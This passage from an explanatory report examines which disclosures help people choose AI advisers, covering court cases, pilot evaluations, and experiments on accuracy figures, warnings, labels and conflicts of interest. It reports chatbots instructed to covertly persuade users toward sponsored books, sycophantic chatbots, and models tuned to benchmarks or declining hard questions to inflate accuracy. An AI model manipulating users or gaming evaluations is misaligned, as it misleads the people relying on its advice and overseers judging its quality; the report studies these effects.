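The California court found that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. That left "trust" as the only factor unique to Anthropic. The court didn't believe officials feared sabotage, partly because the department had kept negotiating after the ban and had told Anthropic "we are very close here". It said the department could choose another vendor but couldn't impose such broad penalties.

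The appeals court took the risk more seriously. Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains a new version, and the majority held that the company's motives don't matter under the 2018 law. Any AI company could change its model this way, so this alone is no reason to prefer one supplier to another. The department could reply that a company that objects to certain uses is more likely to train a new version against them. That is a guess about the company's future conduct, and testing the current model's accuracy would not settle it.

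Judge Karen Henderson warned in her dissent that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to agree to the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation. That risk could also leave buyers with less information. M-26-04 asks vendors to list the inappropriate uses of their models, but a vendor that saw Anthropic lose its military business over two such uses may list fewer.

#### The latest stage

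The California ruling did not undo the designation under the 2018 law. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the Washington appeals court to rehear the case (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). The case was still ongoing in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 20 November Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear it, because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

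The military has been moving from Anthropic to other suppliers. On 11 September, more than six months after Trump's order, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the department expected to finish moving its classified work within weeks. The department could not switch quickly even though it had a direct order from the president, several alternatives under contract and an offer of help from Anthropic.

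Accuracy seems to have played little part in the choice. Hegseth praised Claude's abilities, and government customers gave Anthropic only positive feedback on its performance outside the negotiations over restrictions, according to the company's own evidence in the California case. The department chose suppliers by the terms they would accept, though it could still have ended up with an equally good or better model.

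### A British ministry and Apple

The British government has published a more useful kind of evidence about Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant inside Microsoft's office software. In late 2024 the Department for Business and Trade gave Copilot to about 1,000 staff, and it published an evaluation the following year. Staff reported that Copilot saved them time on many tasks, including data analysis. But in observed tasks, people with Copilot analysed data in Excel more slowly and less accurately than people without it, although they summarised reports faster and better. If the department had relied only on what staff reported, it would have drawn the wrong conclusion about Excel. The trial compared Copilot with having no assistant, so it couldn't show whether a rival product would have been better.

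After comparing suppliers on behalf of its customers, Apple chose Google's Gemini models in January 2026 as the basis for a new version of Siri, the voice assistant on its phones. It said that after careful evaluation it had found Google's technology the most capable foundation. Apple has engineers who can test models on the kinds of request Siri receives, and its reputation suffers when Siri gives bad answers, so its choice is probably better evidence of quality than most defaults. But Apple also had to consider cost, privacy and its other business with Google, and its announcement included no test results. Siri users therefore know that Apple preferred Gemini overall, but not whether Gemini did better than its rivals on questions about medicines or pensions.

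## Experiments on what to disclose

Apple's test results might not have helped Siri's users even if Apple had published them. In experiments, several kinds of disclosure changed what people thought of an adviser but not how they used its advice. Nearly all of these experiments gave each participant a single adviser, so they measure reliance. They are relevant to how people choose an adviser only if a disclosure made people rely more on good advisers than on bad ones, or made them less willing to return to a bad one.

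### Stated accuracy

*The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues, 2024) tested the disclosure of an AI system's accuracy, using transcripts from a 1950s American game show in which three contestants claimed to be the same person and two were lying. Each of 545 participants read five transcripts and guessed who was telling the truth. They then saw the AI's guess for each transcript and could switch to it. The AI was right on one, two or three of the five, and the researchers told roughly half of the participants how many it got right.

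The table shows how often participants switched from their own guess to a different one from the AI, and how switching changed their accuracy. An asterisk marks changes that could easily be due to chance.

| AI's accuracy | Switched, accuracy hidden | Switched, accuracy disclosed | Change in accuracy, hidden | Change in accuracy, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 14% | −5 points | +0.4 points* |
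| 40% | 24% | 17% | −2 points* | +2 points* |
| 60% | 25% | 23% | about +10 points | about +10 points |

Whichever version of the AI they had, participants who didn't know its accuracy typically expected it to be right on three transcripts out of five, and they switched about equally often. Those who knew its accuracy were warier of the two weaker versions. But the benefit of knowing is less certain than the table suggests. With the weakest AI, participants who knew its accuracy ended with 25% of answers right, and those who didn't ended with 26%. The informed group avoided losing accuracy, but its initial guesses had been worse than the other group's.

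Participants also missed much of the benefit of the best AI, even when its accuracy was disclosed. Always following it would have made them right 60% of the time, but those who knew this were right only 46% of the time. On their own, they were right about 37% of the time but estimated about 60%, so the AI seemed no better to them than their own judgment. To decide whether to follow an AI, people need to compare its accuracy with their own, which they tend to misjudge.

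This figure was the AI's score on the same transcripts the participant was judging, so it was more relevant than any figure a company could offer. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) studied the more usual case, where the figure comes from a test on other data. In the first experiment, 1,994 Americans predicted whether people at 40 speed dates would want to see their date again, then saw a model's prediction. Some participants read that the model had been right on 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of an earlier set of dates, and others got no figure.

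The researchers had built four models with those accuracies, but picked 40 dates on which all four made the same predictions. The stated accuracies were therefore true, but the differences between them did not matter for the task. Participants who read 90% or 95% still followed the model more often than the other participants did. Halfway through, everyone learned their own score and that the model had been right on 80% of the dates so far. The stated accuracy explained about 6% of the variation in how often people switched to the model's answer before this feedback, and about 1.4% afterwards. Paying participants 10 cents for each correct prediction made no detectable difference.

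People gave more weight to the model's observed performance when it was poor. In a second experiment, with 757 people, participants whose model had been right only 55% of the time followed it about equally often whether its stated accuracy was 60% or 90%. In a third, with 1,042 people, stated accuracy still had an effect when the figures were further apart (50% and 90%). Yin and colleagues found signs that people compare the model's observed score with their own. This would explain why feedback on both scores is so useful, though few chatbot users ever get feedback on either.

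Yin and colleagues describe an experiment by Kennedy and colleagues that did ask people to choose between models, offering them invented pairs for predicting whether offenders would commit another crime. Participants chose mostly by the amount of training data, the source of the algorithm and the stated accuracy. They less often considered whether the training data was relevant, although relevance is one of the best clues to whether an accuracy figure will hold up on new cases. Hospitals that relied on Epic's figures for its first sepsis model had the same problem.

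People may also trust a model more simply because it comes with an accuracy figure. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), participants tried to spot deceptive texts with a model's help. They trusted the model more when told it was 50% accurate, which is no better than chance when there are two possible answers, than when told nothing about its accuracy. Explaining the percentage as a frequency removed nearly all of the extra trust. The effect isn't dependable, since *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020) found that guidelines and an accuracy statement did not significantly raise trust. But if it is real, a company with a poor model can gain by publishing its score as long as its competitors don't publish theirs. Requiring every company to report results on the same test would remove that advantage.

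### Abstaining and showing confidence

An adviser can also disclose its limits on individual questions, by declining to answer or by showing how sure it is. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) tested declining to answer with 455 people who made eight financial decisions, on topics such as credit cards and retirement. For some participants, the AI displayed "No advice available" on two of the middle four questions. The researchers had told them that the AI would give advice only when it was likely to help. Everyone received advice on the last two questions, and the researchers counted how often people changed their answers on those questions to match the AI's.

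Among the 115 participants who rated their own financial skills highest, abstaining raised acceptance from 38% to 53%. Among the other 340, acceptance fell from 73% to 68%, which could be chance. Because the second group was about three times as large, the two changes nearly cancel out, and a company that looked only at the average would conclude that abstaining made no difference. Wolczynski and colleagues think that confident people get tired of weighing a machine's opinion against their own, and that occasional abstentions give them a rest.

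Abstaining may also have helped partly because it spared participants some unhelpful advice. On the two questions where one AI stayed silent, the other AI recommended a different good option, even to people who had already picked a good one. Confident participants may have found this irritating and ignored the AI afterwards.

The experiment also can't show whether abstaining protects people from errors. The AI's advice was always right and it abstained at random, because the researchers wanted to isolate how people react to abstention. In a real product, the main reason to abstain is that the answer would probably be wrong. Participants also couldn't choose between an AI that abstained and one that always answered, and people with little confidence in their own knowledge might well prefer the one that always answers.

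Evidence on stated confidence is more encouraging. Wolczynski and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kim and colleagues in which phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" reduced over-reliance when people looked up facts. Similarly, in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, people judged answers better once the wording matched the model's real confidence. But knowing that an answer is doubtful helps only if the person has a better source to consult. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) found that confidence scores made people's trust more appropriate but did not make their final decisions more accurate.

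Confidence scores could also help with choosing a chatbot, if a tester published how often each one was right when it sounded sure and how often it was right when it didn't.

### Certification labels

With a certification label, people can rely on someone else's check instead of judging the figures themselves. Scharowski et al. (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 Swiss adults about the Digital Trust Label, which a Swiss foundation developed for digital services. Auditors check a service against 35 criteria on security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users. The survey participants rated their trust in AI systems for low-stakes uses, such as planning a route, and high-stakes uses, such as medical diagnosis. They then learned about the label and rated the same systems again, this time with the label. Trust and willingness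 to use the systems rose, especially for the high-stakes uses.

This shows that people like the idea of a label, but not that a label would lead them to a better adviser, because the survey didn't include a competing system or a poor system that had earned the label. Participants had also just answered questions about the label's importance, so they could easily guess what the researchers expected.

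The label's criteria are a bigger problem for anyone seeking advice. "Reliability" includes keeping the service running, and the published summary of the criteria doesn't mention how often the answers are right. One interviewee noticed this and asked for a criterion requiring the AI to have been 99% correct rather than 80%. The label also lasts three years, with two audits in that time, so a chatbot could keep it through several changes of model.

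Later evidence is mixed. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025), a study of automated investment services, cites a 2024 experiment that found no effect of AI certification labels. It also describes a proposed "trust tipping point", above which a label adds nothing because people already trust the system. Labels would then increase trust most in products that people doubt, whether or not those doubts are justified. People's enthusiasm for labels in surveys is therefore a poor guide to the labels' effects. In one survey the study cites, about 71% of investors who had used automated investment services said professional designations were very important when looking for a financial adviser.

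Fischer, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Communication Gap*, interviewed people about simpler, colour-coded labels modelled on the European Union's energy labels. Interviewees disagreed about whether companies could certify themselves or needed an outside body to do it. The labels also nudged interviewees' priorities towards sustainability. Labels can apparently change which qualities people look for, as well as help people find them, so a privacy badge could draw attention away from accuracy.

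### Warnings about flattery

Some American lawmakers want chatbots to carry warnings. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng et al., 2026) tested three warning labels on 2,610 people who discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot that always took their side. A banner saying only that the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect. A banner warning that it might agree with users "even when you are wrong" and a longer version that mentioned harm to relationships both lowered people's trust in the chatbot. Neither warning reliably changed how right people felt or how willing they were to repair the relationship.

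Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that such warnings may offer a false sense of protection. Their results on reliance support this but don't rule out a small benefit. The researchers had decided in advance to call an effect negligible if its plausible range stayed below 0.15 standard deviations, but the range for the effect on how right people felt reached about 0.2.

The result for selection is a little better. The two specific warnings made people less willing to use the chatbot again, by 0.15 and 0.11 standard deviations. In Cheng and colleagues' earlier live chats, flattery had raised that willingness by roughly 0.3 standard deviations. If the two experiments are comparable, the warnings offset between a third and a half of that increase. But participants only said what they would do, and the effect is small. If someone who saw a warning were randomly paired with someone who didn't, the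 person who didn't would be more willing to return about 54% of the time.

Even this benefit would disappear if every chatbot had to display the same warning, since people couldn't use it to tell a frank chatbot from a flattering one. To help people choose, the warning would have to depend on how each chatbot scored on a common test of sycophancy.

### Conflicts of interest

Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, report an experiment at the University of Bayreuth on whether people discount a chatbot's advice when its provider has money at stake. Participants first decided how much of an income of 100 units to invest in each of six periods, then chose between two funds that tracked the same invented share index. Fund A charged 2 units per purchase and 9% of the final value. Fund B charged 6 units and 3%. For an investment of x units per period,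 the amounts left after fees, before any growth, are

Fund A: (x − 2) × 0.91

Fund B: (x − 6) × 0.97

Someone investing 50 units keeps 43.7 with A and 42.7 with B. Someone investing 100 keeps 89.2 with A and 91.2 with B. Whatever the market does, A is better below about 67 units and B is better above that. Choosing the worse fund is therefore a mistake regardless of the person's attitude to risk.

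Some participants received no advice, and 64% of them chose the better of two funds. The others talked to an adviser that the researchers had randomly assigned to promote one of the funds.

| Adviser | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, no interest mentioned | 87% | 34% |
| Bank's chatbot, interest disclosed | 90% | 35% |
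| Ordinary person on commission, disclosed | 80% | 49% |
| Professional financial adviser on commission, disclosed | 82% | 38% |

Disclosing the bank's interest made no detectable difference. Knowing more about investing didn't protect people either. Among those who invested at least 67 units, who tended to have better financial knowledge, 88% picked the better fund without help, but only 48% did when a chatbot promoted the worse one.

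The disclosure was weak, however. Participants learned that another participant, playing the bank, would receive a bonus that depended on which fund they chose, but not how large the bonus was or which fund would trigger it. A suspicious investor could have guessed that the chatbot would recommend whichever fund paid the bank, and ignored its advice, but few seem to have done so. A more specific disclosure, such as "we earn £2.50 if you choose Fund A", might work better, but the experiment didn't test one.

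User ratings wouldn't have exposed the bad advice either. People rated the neutral chatbot 4.08 on a 1-to-5 scale when it promoted the better fund and 3.75 when it promoted the worse one. Greubel and colleagues suggest using unusually low ratings to trigger an audit. Their main proposal is that firms should not recommend a product that is worse in every case than an available equivalent, unless they record a client-specific reason. That rule would protect people who never read a disclosure.

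#### "Sponsored" labels

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, gave people more explicit information. In their experiments, 2,012 Americans who read e-books each chose a book from a large catalogue. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so people choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

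| How participants found a book | Chose a sponsored book | Correctly identified promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books first | 22% | 3% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 27% | 4% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61% | 18% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 56% | 35% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 41% | 10% |

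The last column is an average score, with zero for anyone who noticed no bias. The share who chose a sponsored book was 5.7 percentage points lower with the warning and labels, but this difference could be due to chance. The margin of error includes a drop of up to about 12 points, so the labels may have helped somewhat, but most of the chatbot's influence remained. The two groups also took part about three weeks apart, and participants had little reason to be on guard because they weren't spending their own money.

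The transcripts suggest why the labels had little effect. The chatbots praised the sponsored books, but they also gave the others short, flat descriptions and added caveats about them. Salvi and colleagues found that people were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot had done this. A label on the sponsored book doesn't disclose that the chatbot described the others unfairly. Some chatbots also presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

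Disclosure can also change how advisers behave. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore had people estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who earned more if the estimates were too high. When the advisers had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and their listeners didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it. Although a chatbot has no conscience, the company behind it might feel freer to promote its own products once it has put a notice on the screen.

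When OpenAI announced advertising in ChatGPT in January 2026, it promised to label the ads, place them below the answers and keep them from influencing the answers. If OpenAI keeps the last promise, ChatGPT will be much closer to the neutral chatbot in the table than to the persuasive one. Keeping ads from influencing the answers probably protects people more than labeling them does. It is also much harder to check than a label, because users can't see the chatbot's instructions.

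### Hygiene grades and surgeon report cards

None of these experiments shows how a whole market would respond to disclosure. Economists have studied such responses in older markets, with mixed results. In January 1998, Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display a hygiene grade in the window, with an A for inspection scores of 90 or more. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that scores rose, customers became more sensitive to hygiene, and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20%.

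Restaurant hygiene grades were for years a favourite example of disclosure that works, but the evidence that they made people healthier is now weak. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that the fall in illness credited to the grades did not hold up with better data. A large salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before the grades were introduced, so cases were going to fall anyway, and they also fell in nearby counties that had not introduced grades. Restaurant scores also bunched at 90, which suggests that some inspectors rounded up. The grades may still have helped people choose restaurants.

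Restaurant hygiene grades still have advantages that AI disclosures mostly lack. Diners see the grade when choosing where to eat, every competing restaurant has one, and an inspector assigns it. An AI equivalent would be a grade for medical or financial accuracy on the screen where people pick a chatbot.

Providers might respond to such a grade in harmful ways, as they did to surgeon report cards. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania published death rates for heart surgery by hospital and surgeon. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) compared elderly patients in those states with patients elsewhere. The report cards improved the matching of patients with hospitals, but they also led providers to avoid sicker patients. On balance, costs rose and health outcomes got worse, particularly for the sickest patients, at least in the short run.

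Surgeons can be tempted to turn away risky patients because doing so lowers their death rate without any improvement in skill. Suppose a surgeon operates on 80 patients with a 2% risk of dying and 20 with a 10% risk. The expected death rate is 3.6%, and it falls to 2% if the surgeon turns away the 20 risky patients. The states adjusted their figures for how ill the patients were, but a surgeon can see signs of risk that the statistics leave out.

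An AI company could do the same by making its chatbot decline hard questions. Its answers would be right more often, but people with hard questions would get no help. A test that also counts unanswered questions, as AA-Omniscience does, would expose this. A company could also tune its model to the published test, as Meta did on Arena.

### What developers disclose now, and who can use it

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford University, scores AI developers out of 100 on how much they reveal about their models. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, partly because the researchers made the test harder by adding new indicators and also added new companies. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. Companies revealed least about their training data, their computing power, and the use and effects of their models,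 though use and effects are what someone looking for an adviser would most like to know about.

The index doesn't measure how good the models are. A company can earn points by publishing a poor result, and a secretive company can still make an accurate model. The index is most useful to researchers, journalists and regulators who want to know what evidence is missing.

European law requires some documentation, but little of it is meant for people seeking advice. Under the AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must prepare technical documents for regulators and information for companies that build on the models. The public gets a summary of the training data. Greubel and colleagues point out that since August 2026, users must also be told that they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious, but not whose interests it serves. That kind of notice had no detectable effect in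 the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues. The Act's rules for high-risk systems go further and require instructions that state how accurate the system is, but the Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't expressly include personal investment advice.

Financial law protects investors more directly. European firms that give investment advice, with or without a chatbot, must act in the client's best interests and assess whether a product suits the client. In the United States, brokers can't satisfy the equivalent rule through disclosure alone. Both rules are meant to protect the many clients who won't understand a disclosure or act on it.

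In autumn 2026, two leading developers let outsiders examine their work more closely. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced in October that six employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, would have access similar to Anthropic staff's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto their reports. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors. They publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

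These assessors mainly study safety, such as whether a model deceives its developers, rather than how often it gives good pension advice. Their reports are useful to governments and large customers, but only indirectly to the public. The same arrangement could work for advice, because an assessor inside the company could test the product people actually use, including its standing instructions, and retest it whenever the model changed. Outside testers such as Which? can't know in advance when the model will change.

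Different disclosures therefore suit different users. A purchasing committee can read a test report, check whether the patients or clients in it resemble its own, and write the findings into a contract. This use by committees was the best argument for keeping the HTI-1 labels on hospital software. A consumer organisation can turn the same report into a simple score. Someone at home with a question about a rash can use that score, or a chatbot answer marked as uncertain, but not a summary of training data.

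| Disclosure | Evidence that it improves selection | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on a common test | Moderate but indirect: people relied less on weak advisers and no less on a good one | The test differs from the user's questions, and people overrate their own accuracy |
| Abstaining when unsure | None yet: the experiment used random silences and offered no choice of adviser | Less confident users may prefer an adviser that always answers |
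| Calibrated confidence | Indirect: people judged individual answers better | Users have no better source for the doubtful answers |
| Certification label | Weak: trust rose in one survey, and a later experiment found no effect | The criteria leave out accuracy, or the model changes after the audit |
| Warning about flattery | Weak: people said they were slightly less willing to return | A warning on every product can't distinguish between them |
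| Conflict of interest or "Sponsored" label | None detected in two large experiments | People follow persuasive advice anyway, and the label doesn't reveal unfair treatment of the alternatives |
| Simple grade at the point of choice | Some from restaurants, but the claimed health benefit did not hold up | Inspectors round up, or providers avoid hard cases, as surgeons did |
| Model documentation | None for consumers; plausible for expert buyers | Few buyers can interpret it, and much of it isn't public |
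| Independent assessors' reports | None yet: the arrangements are only weeks old | The assessors study safety more than the quality of advice |
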